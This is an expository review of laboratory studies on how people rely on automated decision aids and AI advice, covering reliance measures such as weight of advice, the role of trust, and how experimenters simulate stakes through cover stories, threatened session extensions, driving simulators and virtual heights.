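# High stakes and financial incentives in laboratory studies of reliance on automation and AI

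## How studies measure reliance on an automated aid

People rely on automation when they let an automated system determine the outcome of a task, for example by following its advice or leaving its output unchecked. Much of the laboratory research concerns decision aids, which are automated or AI systems that recommend an answer or action but leave the final decision to a person. Examples include a flight-deck checklist that names the engine to shut down and software that suggests a diagnosis to a radiologist. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists run experiments with these aids to find out when people follow or ignore them.

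Laboratory studies of reliance on automation are meant to help people whose mistakes do harm. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly engaged a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that the operators had acted in line with the system's automated threat classification. A participant in an experiment who follows a wrong recommendation usually loses a few cents or nothing. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of how 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions paid their online participants, quotes one scheme that added 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Experimenters cannot recreate the missile crew's situation, but they can observe in detail what people do with advice, and they have settled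 on a fairly standard way of doing so.

### A typical experiment

Studies usually recruit people who do not do the job in question. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a web platform. The average study had about 309 participants, and nearly half of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise.

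Participants read instructions and practise. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people each completed four practice rounds before the 32 rounds that counted.

The main part of a study is a series of short trials in a format psychologists call the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge and the aid as advisor. In a trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a person's profile, makes a prediction with two possible answers, and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then displays the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. The participant must pick out the features the explanation highlights to show that they have read it. Finally, they keep or change their prediction and rate their confidence again.

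Unless participants give a first answer before they see the advice, a researcher cannot tell whether someone who agrees with the aid was influenced by it. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected a first answer, and four showed the advice alongside the problem from the start; the counts overlap because some studies ran several experiments. The two-step format is less realistic because it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas a doctor whose software has already marked the scan may never form an independent opinion. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, which lets the experimenter decide in advance on which trials the advice will be wrong.

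Participants are paid at the end of the study. Flat payment is a fixed sum for taking part, while performance-linked payment depends on the participant's results, through a bonus, a penalty or a prize. Many studies combine the two. Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues examined, 83 reported a base payment, 52 a bonus, and 47 both. The part that depends on performance can be small. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment that paid for accurate final decisions, expected pay ranged from £11.40 an hour for someone with average unaided accuracy to £13.80 for someone who got 25 of 30 cases right.

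### Overreliance, underreliance and trust

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong and the person's own judgement would have done better. In a classic flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), as summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots had to respond to an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of these pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

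Shutting down the wrong engine in response to a false cue is an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The judge-advisor format is poorly suited to studying omissions because its aid gives a recommendation on every trial, so participants never face a missing alert.

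Underreliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring the aid when following it would have led to a better result. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, though they accept that trust guides reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This means that the person cannot be sure the aid will perform well and has something to lose if it fails. A laboratory task without consequences may not meet the second condition.

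Other authors had defined trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See object to these definitions on the basis of a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. Workload, operators' confidence in their own skill and other factors can affect whether an attitude leads to the act. If researchers equate trust with the act, they have to interpret the effect of every such factor as a change in trust.

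So people can rely heavily on an aid they trust little. An operator with several alarms sounding may doubt the aid but follow it anyway because there is no time to check the raw readings. A laboratory participant may do the same because checking takes effort and a wrong answer carries no penalty. Lee and See also mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.

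Careful studies measure trust and reliance separately. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with a car that could drive itself for stretches. Eight times in each drive, they asked the drivers to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7. They measured reliance by recording how much the drivers used the automation and how much they monitored the driving. Several earlier driving studies had found a correlation between trust ratings and monitoring, but others had found none, as Ebinger and colleagues note, so a questionnaire about trust is a weak substitute for a record of what people did.

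### Counting agreement, overrides and checks

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the aid's. It overstates the aid's influence because it includes cases where the participant would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this problem by including only trials on which the participant initially disagreed with the aid. It is the share of those trials on which the participant then changed to the aid's answer. An override is a final answer that differs from the aid's recommendation.

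None of these counts reflects whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore uses two further measures, both based on trials where the participant and the aid initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is, of the trials where the aid was right and the participant was initially wrong, the share on which the participant switched to the aid's answer. Relative self-reliance is, of the trials where the participant was initially right and the aid was wrong, the share on which the participant kept their own answer. Higher values on both measures mean that the participant is better at telling good advice from bad.

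An invented example shows how much the cruder counts can leave out. Anna and Ben each judge the same 20 cases, with two possible answers per case. The aid is right on 15. Before seeing its advice, both agree with it on ten cases and are right on nine of them. On the ten where they disagree with it, the aid is right six times and the participant four. Each then switches to the aid's answer on five cases, but they choose different ones.

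| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Switch fraction | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct before advice | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Correct after advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Measured only by agreement and switching, Anna and Ben are equally reliant, but the advice raised Anna's score from 13 correct answers to 18 and lowered Ben's from 13 to 10.

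Researchers still disagree about how to count cases in which the aid and the participant were both wrong from the start. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice counts as overreliance. The newer scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes these cases because the advice made no difference to the answer. The choice affects published overreliance rates. The two counts will be close on an easy task, but on a hard one, where people often make the same mistakes as the aid, the traditional count will include many errors that the advice did not cause.

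Other measures concern what people do before they settle on an answer. If the advice appears only on demand, researchers can count how often participants ask for it. Asking suggests interest in the advice, but a participant may compare it with their own view and then override it. Researchers can also record how much participants check the raw information behind a recommendation, such as how many of the relevant instrument readings they open before accepting a diagnosis, how long they spend on them, or how closely they watch the road in a driving simulator. When the aid is right, these records can distinguish participants who verified the recommendation from those who accepted it without checking, even though both gave the same answer.

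### Weight of advice

Many tasks ask for a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, and there a person can follow advice part of the way. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, for example, had almost 1,500 participants estimate prices and gave about two-thirds of them an algorithm's advice. The usual measure for such tasks is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

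weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates that a flat rents for €60 a night, the aid recommends €100, and the participant settles on €80. The weight of advice is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it completely. The value falls below 0 if they move away from the advice and rises above 1 if they overshoot it. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined for that trial.

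Two studies that both report "weight of advice" may have calculated different things, because there is more than one way to average it. The same movement in euros gives a larger ratio when the gap is small, so the choice of method can change the result considerably. Suppose a participant moves €10 across a gap of €40 on one trial and €4 across a gap of €4 on the next. The two weights are 0.25 and 1, with a mean of about 0.63. Fitting a single least-squares line through the origin to both trials instead gives a weight of about 0.26, because the trial with the large gap has far more influence on the fit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a pooled weight of 0.65 on a company's AI forecast (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) and notes that a simple average across participants may differ.

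### Why more reliance can be better or worse

Neither a weight of 0.5 nor an agreement rate of 75% shows how good the resulting decisions were. If the flat in the example really rents for €95, moving from €60 to €80 cut the participant's error from €35 to €15, and adopting the advice fully would have cut it to €5. If the flat rents for €65, the same move tripled the error from €5 to €15.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI explanations in decision-making, points out that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the automation. Anna and Ben were each right on 13 of 20 cases without help, and the aid was right on 15. If Ben had accepted every recommendation unread, he would have got 15 cases right instead of 10. But if the aid had been right on only ten cases, accepting everything would have left him with three fewer correct answers than he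 got alone. Anna had to tell the good advice from the bad to get 18 right, because always accepting the aid's advice would have given her 15 and always ignoring it would have given her 13.

The experimenter often sets the aid's accuracy, and so determines whether following it improves participants' scores. If the aid is right 95% of the time, almost anything that makes lay participants follow it more often will raise their scores, including inattention. But inattention will lower the score of anyone who does better alone if the aid is right only 55% of the time.

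## What a laboratory task lacks when errors harm no one

Experimenters can set an aid's accuracy, but they cannot let a participant crash an aircraft or miss a real tumour. Laboratory sessions lack several conditions under which pilots, doctors and missile crews use their aids: danger to themselves, harm to other people, accountability to courts and employers, professional expertise, years of use of an aid that is nearly always right, and failures so rare that an operator may never encounter one. Some of these omissions probably make participants look more reliant than professionals, others probably make them look less reliant, and for a few the direction is unclear, so readers cannot simply adjust for them in one direction.

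### Danger and harm to other people

A pilot who accepts an automated system's wrong diagnosis may die, whereas a laboratory participant loses at most a small bonus, which may not justify the effort of checking. The lack of physical danger therefore probably increases overreliance in experiments, and some researchers simulate danger with virtual heights or driving simulators. However, danger at work often comes with fear and too little time to check, so people may rely on automation less in an untimed experiment than they would at work.

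Physical danger does not always make people careful either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a case study of automation bias among Tesla drivers, who could be hurt in a crash themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when other information contradicts it. Such cases usually come to light because something went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how many drivers stay attentive out of fear.

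In many jobs an error hurts someone other than the person who makes it, and the two possible errors rarely do equal harm. Missing a cancer usually does more damage than ordering an unnecessary second scan, so a radiologist may readily accept the software's warnings but double-check its all-clears. The Patriot crew risked causing grave harm either way, since firing at a friendly aircraft kills the people aboard and holding fire against a real missile may kill the troops below.

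Laboratory scoring often removes the difference in severity between missing a fault and acting on a false alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had participants inspect containers in a simulated chemical plant with the help of an alarm. Participants lost two points for either ignoring a faulty container or repairing a sound one, so they had no reason to fear one mistake more than the other. When errors harm no one else, the distortion may therefore be greater in which recommendations people follow than in how many they follow.

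### Answerability

Professionals who make a serious mistake may have to explain it to a supervisor, a licensing board or a court. If this prospect makes them check an aid's advice more, experiments with anonymous participants overstate overreliance. But it could also make them follow the advice more. Where a hospital has approved an aid, a doctor may find a wrong decision easier to defend if the aid recommended it, and overriding a warning that turns out to be right leaves a damaging record. Anonymous participants have no such motive for following advice they doubt, so experiments would understate reliance in these settings.

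Accountability is probably the easiest of the missing consequences to recreate in part, because an experimenter can tell participants that they will have to justify their decisions afterwards. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied how this pressure affected students and commercial pilots performing simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

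Feeling accountable is different from being held accountable by an experimenter. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability did check more, but the researchers found this link only in a post hoc analysis. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. The pilot data in the two reports may overlap, so the reports should not count as independent findings.

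Students may respond more than pilots to an instruction that they will be held accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which errors stand for shooting at one's own side or overlooking an enemy. An automated aid was right 60% of the time for some and 80% for others. Participants with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The sample is small for a comparison of four conditions. Results for pilots and students might differ because pilots bring a professional sense of responsibility into the simulator, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, while students start with almost none. Neither group could lose a licence or face a lawsuit over errors in the session.

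### Expertise and long use of the same aid

Lay participants often lack the knowledge to recognise bad advice, which should make them more likely than professionals to follow it. Experienced doctors may also dismiss good advice because they trust their own judgement, and researchers cannot learn how often this happens by studying students.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from overreliance. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the inexperienced were more likely to follow them. In an older study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were instead more prone to errors of omission. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder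 in which pilots received automated advice about ice forming on the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Testing professionals instead of students would therefore change the rate of overreliance, but nobody can predict by how much or in which direction.

Comparing professionals with students is difficult partly because professionals both know more about the task and have usually spent much longer with the aid. Someone who has seen a system give the right answer every working day for five years has good reason to stop checking it. Participants in a laboratory study first use the aid during the session, and the experimenter usually warns them that it can fail.

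*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid announced 94% of the events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students who used it estimated both figures at about 81% to 82% on average. Operators who had used an aid for years without trouble would hardly guess so low, so in this respect a laboratory probably understates how much people rely on an aid at work.

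Long use can also make people more selective about when they rely on an aid, but only if they see it fail and learn which kinds of case it gets wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had never seen the aid fail during training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without properly verifying them. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did. A radiologist who has caught several of the software's mistakes may therefore behave more like a laboratory participant than like a colleague who has caught none.

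### Rare failures and planted errors

Some aids fail too seldom for an experiment to observe the failures directly. Suppose an aid errs once in 10,000 cases on average, and each case is independent of the others. The probability that it errs at least once in a session of 100 trials is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In a study with 100 participants, about 99 would never see the aid make a mistake, and the researcher would learn almost nothing about how people respond to one.

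Experimenters therefore plant errors by programming the aid to be wrong on chosen trials. The students in Skitka's study encountered 100 events. On six of them the aid failed to announce something it should have, which gave participants a chance to make an error of omission. On another six it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, which allowed an error of commission. The experimenters told participants that the aid was fallible but the other instruments were always accurate, so it was clear which source to believe. The 100 events took about 67 minutes. At that pace, an aid that erred once in 10,000 cases would need more than 1,300 hours per participant to produce 12 errors.

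Planting errors lets researchers observe how people respond to them, but it also changes what a sensible person would do. If checking an instruction takes ten seconds and six instructions in 100 are wrong, someone who checks them all will find an error about every three minutes of checking. If one in 10,000 is wrong, they will spend about 28 hours checking for each error they find. Skipping the check is careless in the first case but may be reasonable in the second, unless an error would be catastrophic, which a laboratory task cannot allow.

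The planted errors also lower the measured benefit of the aid. On the 88 events where Skitka's aid worked, students who had it responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. Across all 100 events, the gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to five. With a realistic failure rate, it would have stayed close to 13. Judging whether an aid does more good than harm at work therefore requires recalculating the total with the error rate found there.

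Participants also learn from the errors, because a failure strongly affects later behaviour. They are more suspicious by the second planted error than they were at the first, and by the sixth they may have changed their whole approach. This should reduce overreliance, so a study with frequent errors probably understates how often an experienced operator would miss a rare one. Skitka's students nevertheless followed the aid an average of 3.92 of the six times its instruction was wrong. Almost a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

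An experimenter can reduce this learning by planting a single error late in the session. Each participant then supplies only one observation, so the study needs far more people to estimate the rate of overreliance precisely. The result can still depend heavily on the details of the task and the training. In the life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues recount, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% did in another.

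### Whether trust matters only when there is something to lose

A lack of stakes may change both how much people rely on an aid and how their feelings about it affect their behaviour. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and some researchers infer that trust will guide reliance only when the person has something to lose.

If a wrong answer has no consequences, a participant who trusts the aid and one who doubts it may both accept every recommendation without reading it. They will then behave the same way even though they report different levels of trust on a questionnaire. If a wrong answer means losing an hour of their time, the doubter has a reason to check and the other participant still sees little need, so trust predicts what they do. At very high stakes the connection might weaken again, since even people who trust an aid may check it when a mistake could kill someone.

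Researchers test such claims with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Here they ask whether a more reliable aid makes people trust it more, and whether this trust makes them follow it. Much of this work uses alarms, and alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in their narrower sense means carrying on with other work while it is silent.

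Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, compared two levels of risk. Their 88 participants performed a flight task while responding to a signalling system, which was 90% reliable in one condition and 60% in the other. For some participants the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly missed events. The experimenters told the high-risk group, but not the low-risk group, that poor performance would extend the session without further compensation.

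More false alarms made participants less likely to comply, and trust accounted for part of this effect, but only in the high-risk group. The component of trust responsible was purpose, a person's understanding of why the system exists. In the same group, false alarms also affected how people behaved when the alarm was silent, through their understanding of how the system works. Missed events also reduced reliance on silence, but the analysis favoured the conclusion that trust played no part in this effect. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation with the same design, Chancey (2016) argues that trust can mediate an effect only if the person faces an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system and recognises a risk. People face such a choice when an alarm sounds, but nothing prompts a decision during silence.

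Chancey and Handley found that trust linked the properties of an alarm to people's responses only under high risk. Two earlier studies, neither of which manipulated risk, appear consistent with this result. Bustamante (2009) used structural equation models, which estimate several such pathways at once, and found little evidence of the link. Wiczorek and Manzey reached a similar conclusion in their chemical plant study.

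That is weaker support than it looks, because a study that does not vary risk cannot show that the absence of risk caused its result. The experiments also differed in their tasks, alarms and measures of trust. Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment had stakes too. Participants received €7 for attending and could earn up to €8 more, over half of the maximum payment, depending on their points. It is unclear whether losing a few euros feels worse than staying longer in a laboratory, and therefore whether this study belongs on the low-risk side of the comparison.

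Wiczorek and Manzey suggest a different explanation. Their 56 participants could not check any raw data to see whether an alarm was genuine, so they had little chance to learn how the system worked, which is one of the usual grounds for trust. They could only go by how often its alarms had been right. The proportion of genuine alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across five groups. The group whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded least often, but the group whose alarms were right half the time reported the least trust. Participants may have taken the trust question to be about predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always false is consistent. Trust fell and then rose as reliability improved, while the response rate mainly rose, so trust is unlikely to explain the response rate.

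The correlations lead to the same conclusion. Perceived reliability correlated at 0.65 with the response rate and at 0.30 with trust, and trust correlated at 0.35 with the response rate. Given these values, holding trust constant lowers the standardised effect of perceived reliability only from 0.65 to about 0.60. The separate effect of trust is about 0.17, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with a sample of 56, so a small mediating effect could have gone undetected.

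Only some of the behaviour fits Wiczorek and Manzey's conclusion that their participants rationally considered which strategy was most efficient. Under the scoring rule, participants earned most by repairing the container after every alarm if more than half the alarms were genuine, and by ignoring every alarm if fewer than half were. With the two most reliable alarms, they responded over 90% of the time, close to the best strategy. With the less reliable ones, they responded about as often as they thought the alarm was right, and so earned fewer points than they could have.

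Other experiments found a role for trust without raising the stakes. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015), 44 participants used a signalling system in a flight simulation. The experiment varied the system's reliability and the kind of error it made, but not the level of risk. Trust mediated part of the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not the effect on their reaction times. The paper concludes that researchers should be cautious about treating trust as the main link. Drzakowski (2005) had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives in a simulated security check, with an optional automatic screener. Greater trust in the screener increased its use.

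These results make it doubtful that trust guides behaviour *only* when there is something to lose. Perhaps participants in ordinary experiments feel they have something at stake, such as their pride or the experimenter's opinion of them. The evidence better fits a more modest claim, that greater risk strengthens the connection between trust and behaviour. Even this claim rests largely on Chancey and Handley's comparison of two groups of 44, which tested several components of trust and could easily have missed a weak effect in the low-risk group. In all mediation studies of this kind, experimenters can assign people to a more or less reliable alarm but not to a level of trust, so some other belief that accompanies trust may be affecting their behaviour instead.

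If the modest claim is right, experiments without stakes could mislead designers of aids. For example, a designer might add an explanation that makes people trust an aid less when its advice is uncertain. In an experiment without stakes, trust ratings might change while reliance stays the same, and the designer might discard a feature that would have helped a doctor treating a real patient.

### Finding a cause without knowing its size

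Researchers who defend laboratory work can reply that it does not have to reproduce the frequency of errors in a cockpit or a hospital, because an experiment can establish that one thing causes another even if the effect is much larger or smaller at work. In Skitka's comparison, for example, students who had an aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so the obvious explanation is that the aid made people less watchful. The experiment gives a good reason to look for the same lapse among airline pilots, though not to expect them to miss 41% of the events that their automation fails to report.

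Experiments can also show why an operator followed a wrong recommendation, which an accident inquiry may be unable to establish. The life-support simulation in Manzey and colleagues' experiments hid each instrument reading until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each participant had opened. They found three reasons why participants followed wrong recommendations. Some did not check all the information they needed, some saw the contradictory reading but gave it too little weight, and some opened the right display without taking in what it showed. Making the readings easier to reach might help participants who did not check them, but would do little for those who discounted what they saw.

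The reply is weaker when a missing condition determines whether a cause operates at all. If low stakes only halve an effect, its direction stays the same. But if people act on their doubts about an aid only when they have something to lose, an experiment without stakes will not detect the effect of those doubts, however many people take part. The researcher has to vary the stakes within the experiment, as Chancey and Handley did, or compare the result with what people do in the field.

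## How researchers simulate danger and what participants do

Researchers vary the stakes within an experiment by making a mistake seem more likely or more harmful in one condition than in another. This changes what they call situational risk, the probability of a bad event in the task combined with its severity. For example, a simulated car that starts to swerve makes an accident more likely, and a simulated walkway 70 metres up instead of half a metre makes a fall worse. Nobody can get hurt in either case, so the experiment works only if participants react to a danger that they know or could guess is unreal.

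The methods differ in how directly participants feel the consequence of a mistake. Some experimenters only tell participants that their mistakes will harm imaginary people. Others threaten to make the session longer, put participants in a simulated car, let them fall in virtual reality or fill a corridor with smoke. Some of the most vivid experiments had no calm condition for comparison, so they show how people behaved under threat but not whether the threat changed their behavior.

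### Cover stories

The easiest way to suggest danger is to describe it. Perkins and colleagues (2010) asked participants to plan a route with an automated aid and told them about driving hazards along the way. Participants relied on the aid less when the hazards were greater.

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, appear to have found the opposite. Their 40 participants chose a route for a military convoy, using an automated map and a human adviser's recommendation. Three scenarios presented a low, moderate or high potential for attack. Participants followed the human adviser less in the riskier decisions, and Lyons and Stokes took this to suggest that participants relied more on the automation. When asked about their intentions, however, participants reported no such difference.

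A simpler explanation is that the human adviser gave bad advice in the high-risk scenario. The adviser proposed a route without giving reasons, and in that scenario the route always contradicted the map's record of past attacks. The map was the only evidence participants had, so they had good reason to reject the adviser's route even if they didn't prefer machines to people. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by having a machine make the unexplained recommendation and a person report the past attacks.

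In their paper *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) also questioned how consistent the human adviser had been. They gave 126 students a similar convoy task in an online survey. The map marked the sites of past roadside bombs and areas of insurgent activity, and an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended a different route from the one the map favoured. Students who thought the situation was riskier reported more trust in the officer, but perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map.

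Pearson and colleagues analysed trust instead of the choice of route, so their result does not directly contradict Lyons and Stokes. They also measured how risky the task felt without varying the risk, so trust may have influenced perceived risk instead of the reverse. A student who trusted the officer may have taken his warning more seriously and therefore rated the danger higher. The average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, but it is hard to know what the students were rating, since they were in no danger themselves and the soldiers were fictional.

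Participants' backgrounds also affect how they respond to such a story. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants experienced the convoy scenario differently and made different decisions. A soldier who knows what a roadside bomb does to a vehicle may perceive a very different level of risk from a student who sees the same text as a puzzle about dots on a map.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants control an imaginary armed drone and tried to make the cover story more convincing. According to Murray's University of California news release, *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They urged participants to treat the simulation as real and not to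 kill innocent people by mistake.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The robot had described itself as fallible, but participants did not know its advice was random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they had been right.

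In the first of two experiments, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% of the cases where it agreed. Their first answers were right on 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it did, so they had some sense of which answers were weak. On average, they had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 for the answers they abandoned and 66 for those they kept.

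Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants took the task seriously because they said they did, and because those who first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified an enemy. The second finding fits a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But we can't tell from the experiment how the stakes affected reliance, because it had no harmless version, such as sorting pictures of parcels. People who are unsure what they saw might follow a robot just as often when sorting parcels.

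*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, describes more sceptical participants. None of those with a robot adviser wrote that they followed it blindly, and some objected that a computer program cannot know what is morally right. These explanations are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people do not always notice or admit how much advice has influenced them. The difference in tasks also matters, because these participants could reason about a moral dilemma for themselves, whereas Holbrook's had only a fading memory of a picture.

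### The threat of a longer session

Chancey and Handley threatened participants' own time, so the threat did not depend on sympathy for imaginary victims. Sato and colleagues (2020) used a similar threat to study attention and trust in a simplified flight simulator.

Sato and colleagues recruited 40 people at Old Dominion University in Virginia, who took part for course credit. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of the screen while watching four engine gauges. An alarm warned them of faults but was right 70% of the time, with 14 genuine alarms and six false ones in each 20-minute block. Each participant did one block with an easier joystick task and one with a harder one. The experimenters told half of the participants that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment. They never carried out the threat, and they explained the deception afterwards.

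Participants seem to have believed the threat. After the practice session, those under threat rated the risk at an average of 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the others. But Sato and colleagues could not show that the threat changed what participants did. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. A factor near 1 means the two models fit about equally well, and most of the factors for the threat's effect on trust, eye movements, response times and errors lay between one third and 1. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out a modest effect.

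One result did reach the usual threshold for moderate evidence. When the joystick task was harder, participants without the threat reported somewhat less trust in the alarm's performance (42.8 compared with 46.3), while those under threat reported somewhat more (48.5 compared with 45.2). This reversal is hard to interpret because participants did not find the harder version more demanding, and the difference within each group was weakly supported on its own.

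The design also left participants little opportunity to rely on the alarm without checking. The alarm warned that something was wrong but did not identify the faulty gauge, so they had to look at the gauges whenever it went off. Because they already had to check, higher stakes could not make them check much more. The lack of a clear change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that threats of this kind do not work.

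### A drive in the rain

A driving simulator puts participants in the situation the experimenter wants them to fear. Ebinger and colleagues describe an earlier desk-based driving game in which players came across burning cars and corpses on the road. Players took over from the automation more often in more extreme situations.

The 40 drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' own experiment had little or no experience of automated driving. They could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the car drove itself, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over whenever they thought it necessary. Each drive covered the same 33 kilometres of motorway and lasted about 15 minutes.

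In the low-risk drive, the sun shone and the car drove reliably. The high-risk drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The experimenters also told drivers that half of the advertised payment depended on how well the drive went. They paid everyone in full, but drivers learned this only after the experiment.

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
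|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less, took over more often and spent more time watching the road. All three differences are large and statistically clear. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers adapt both their trust and their reliance to risk.

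The experiment cannot show which change in the drive caused this. Rain gives people a reason to watch the road in any car, automated or not. The threat of losing pay makes mistakes more costly, but it may also encourage drivers to take over simply because they think the experimenter is assessing their own driving. The swerves are the biggest problem with the design because they are evidence that the automation works badly, so drivers who trust the car less may be responding to its poor performance rather than to the danger.

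A third drive had neither the rain nor the threatened pay, but the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% after these failures when they came early in the drive and 35% when they came late. By comparison, trust differed by about 34% between the low-risk and high-risk drives. The comparison is rough, since the strong swerves were more alarming and the third drive's figures come from ratings just before and after a failure, but it shows that bad driving by the car can lower trust this much without any other threat.

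Every participant did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their hypothesis, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. The argument is reasonable for trust but less convincing for monitoring, since some drivers may have tired of the videos by the second drive. Having half of the drivers start in the rain could have settled the matter, but the project's other research questions prevented this.

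Ebinger and colleagues report no ratings of perceived risk, so it is also unclear how dangerous the drives felt. They chose bad weather because an earlier simulator study had found it effective. Other driving researchers have examined the feeling of risk directly. For example, *No Risk No Trust* (2019) used nine driving scenarios to investigate what makes a situation seem risky in a highly automated car.

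### A fall in virtual reality

The psychologists Steffen Hoesterey and Linda Onnasch built a virtual-reality setting in which a mistake could make participants fall. In a first study, *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (2021), they tested whether a greater virtual height felt riskier. Participants' own reports and objective measures both indicated that it did, with medium to large effects.

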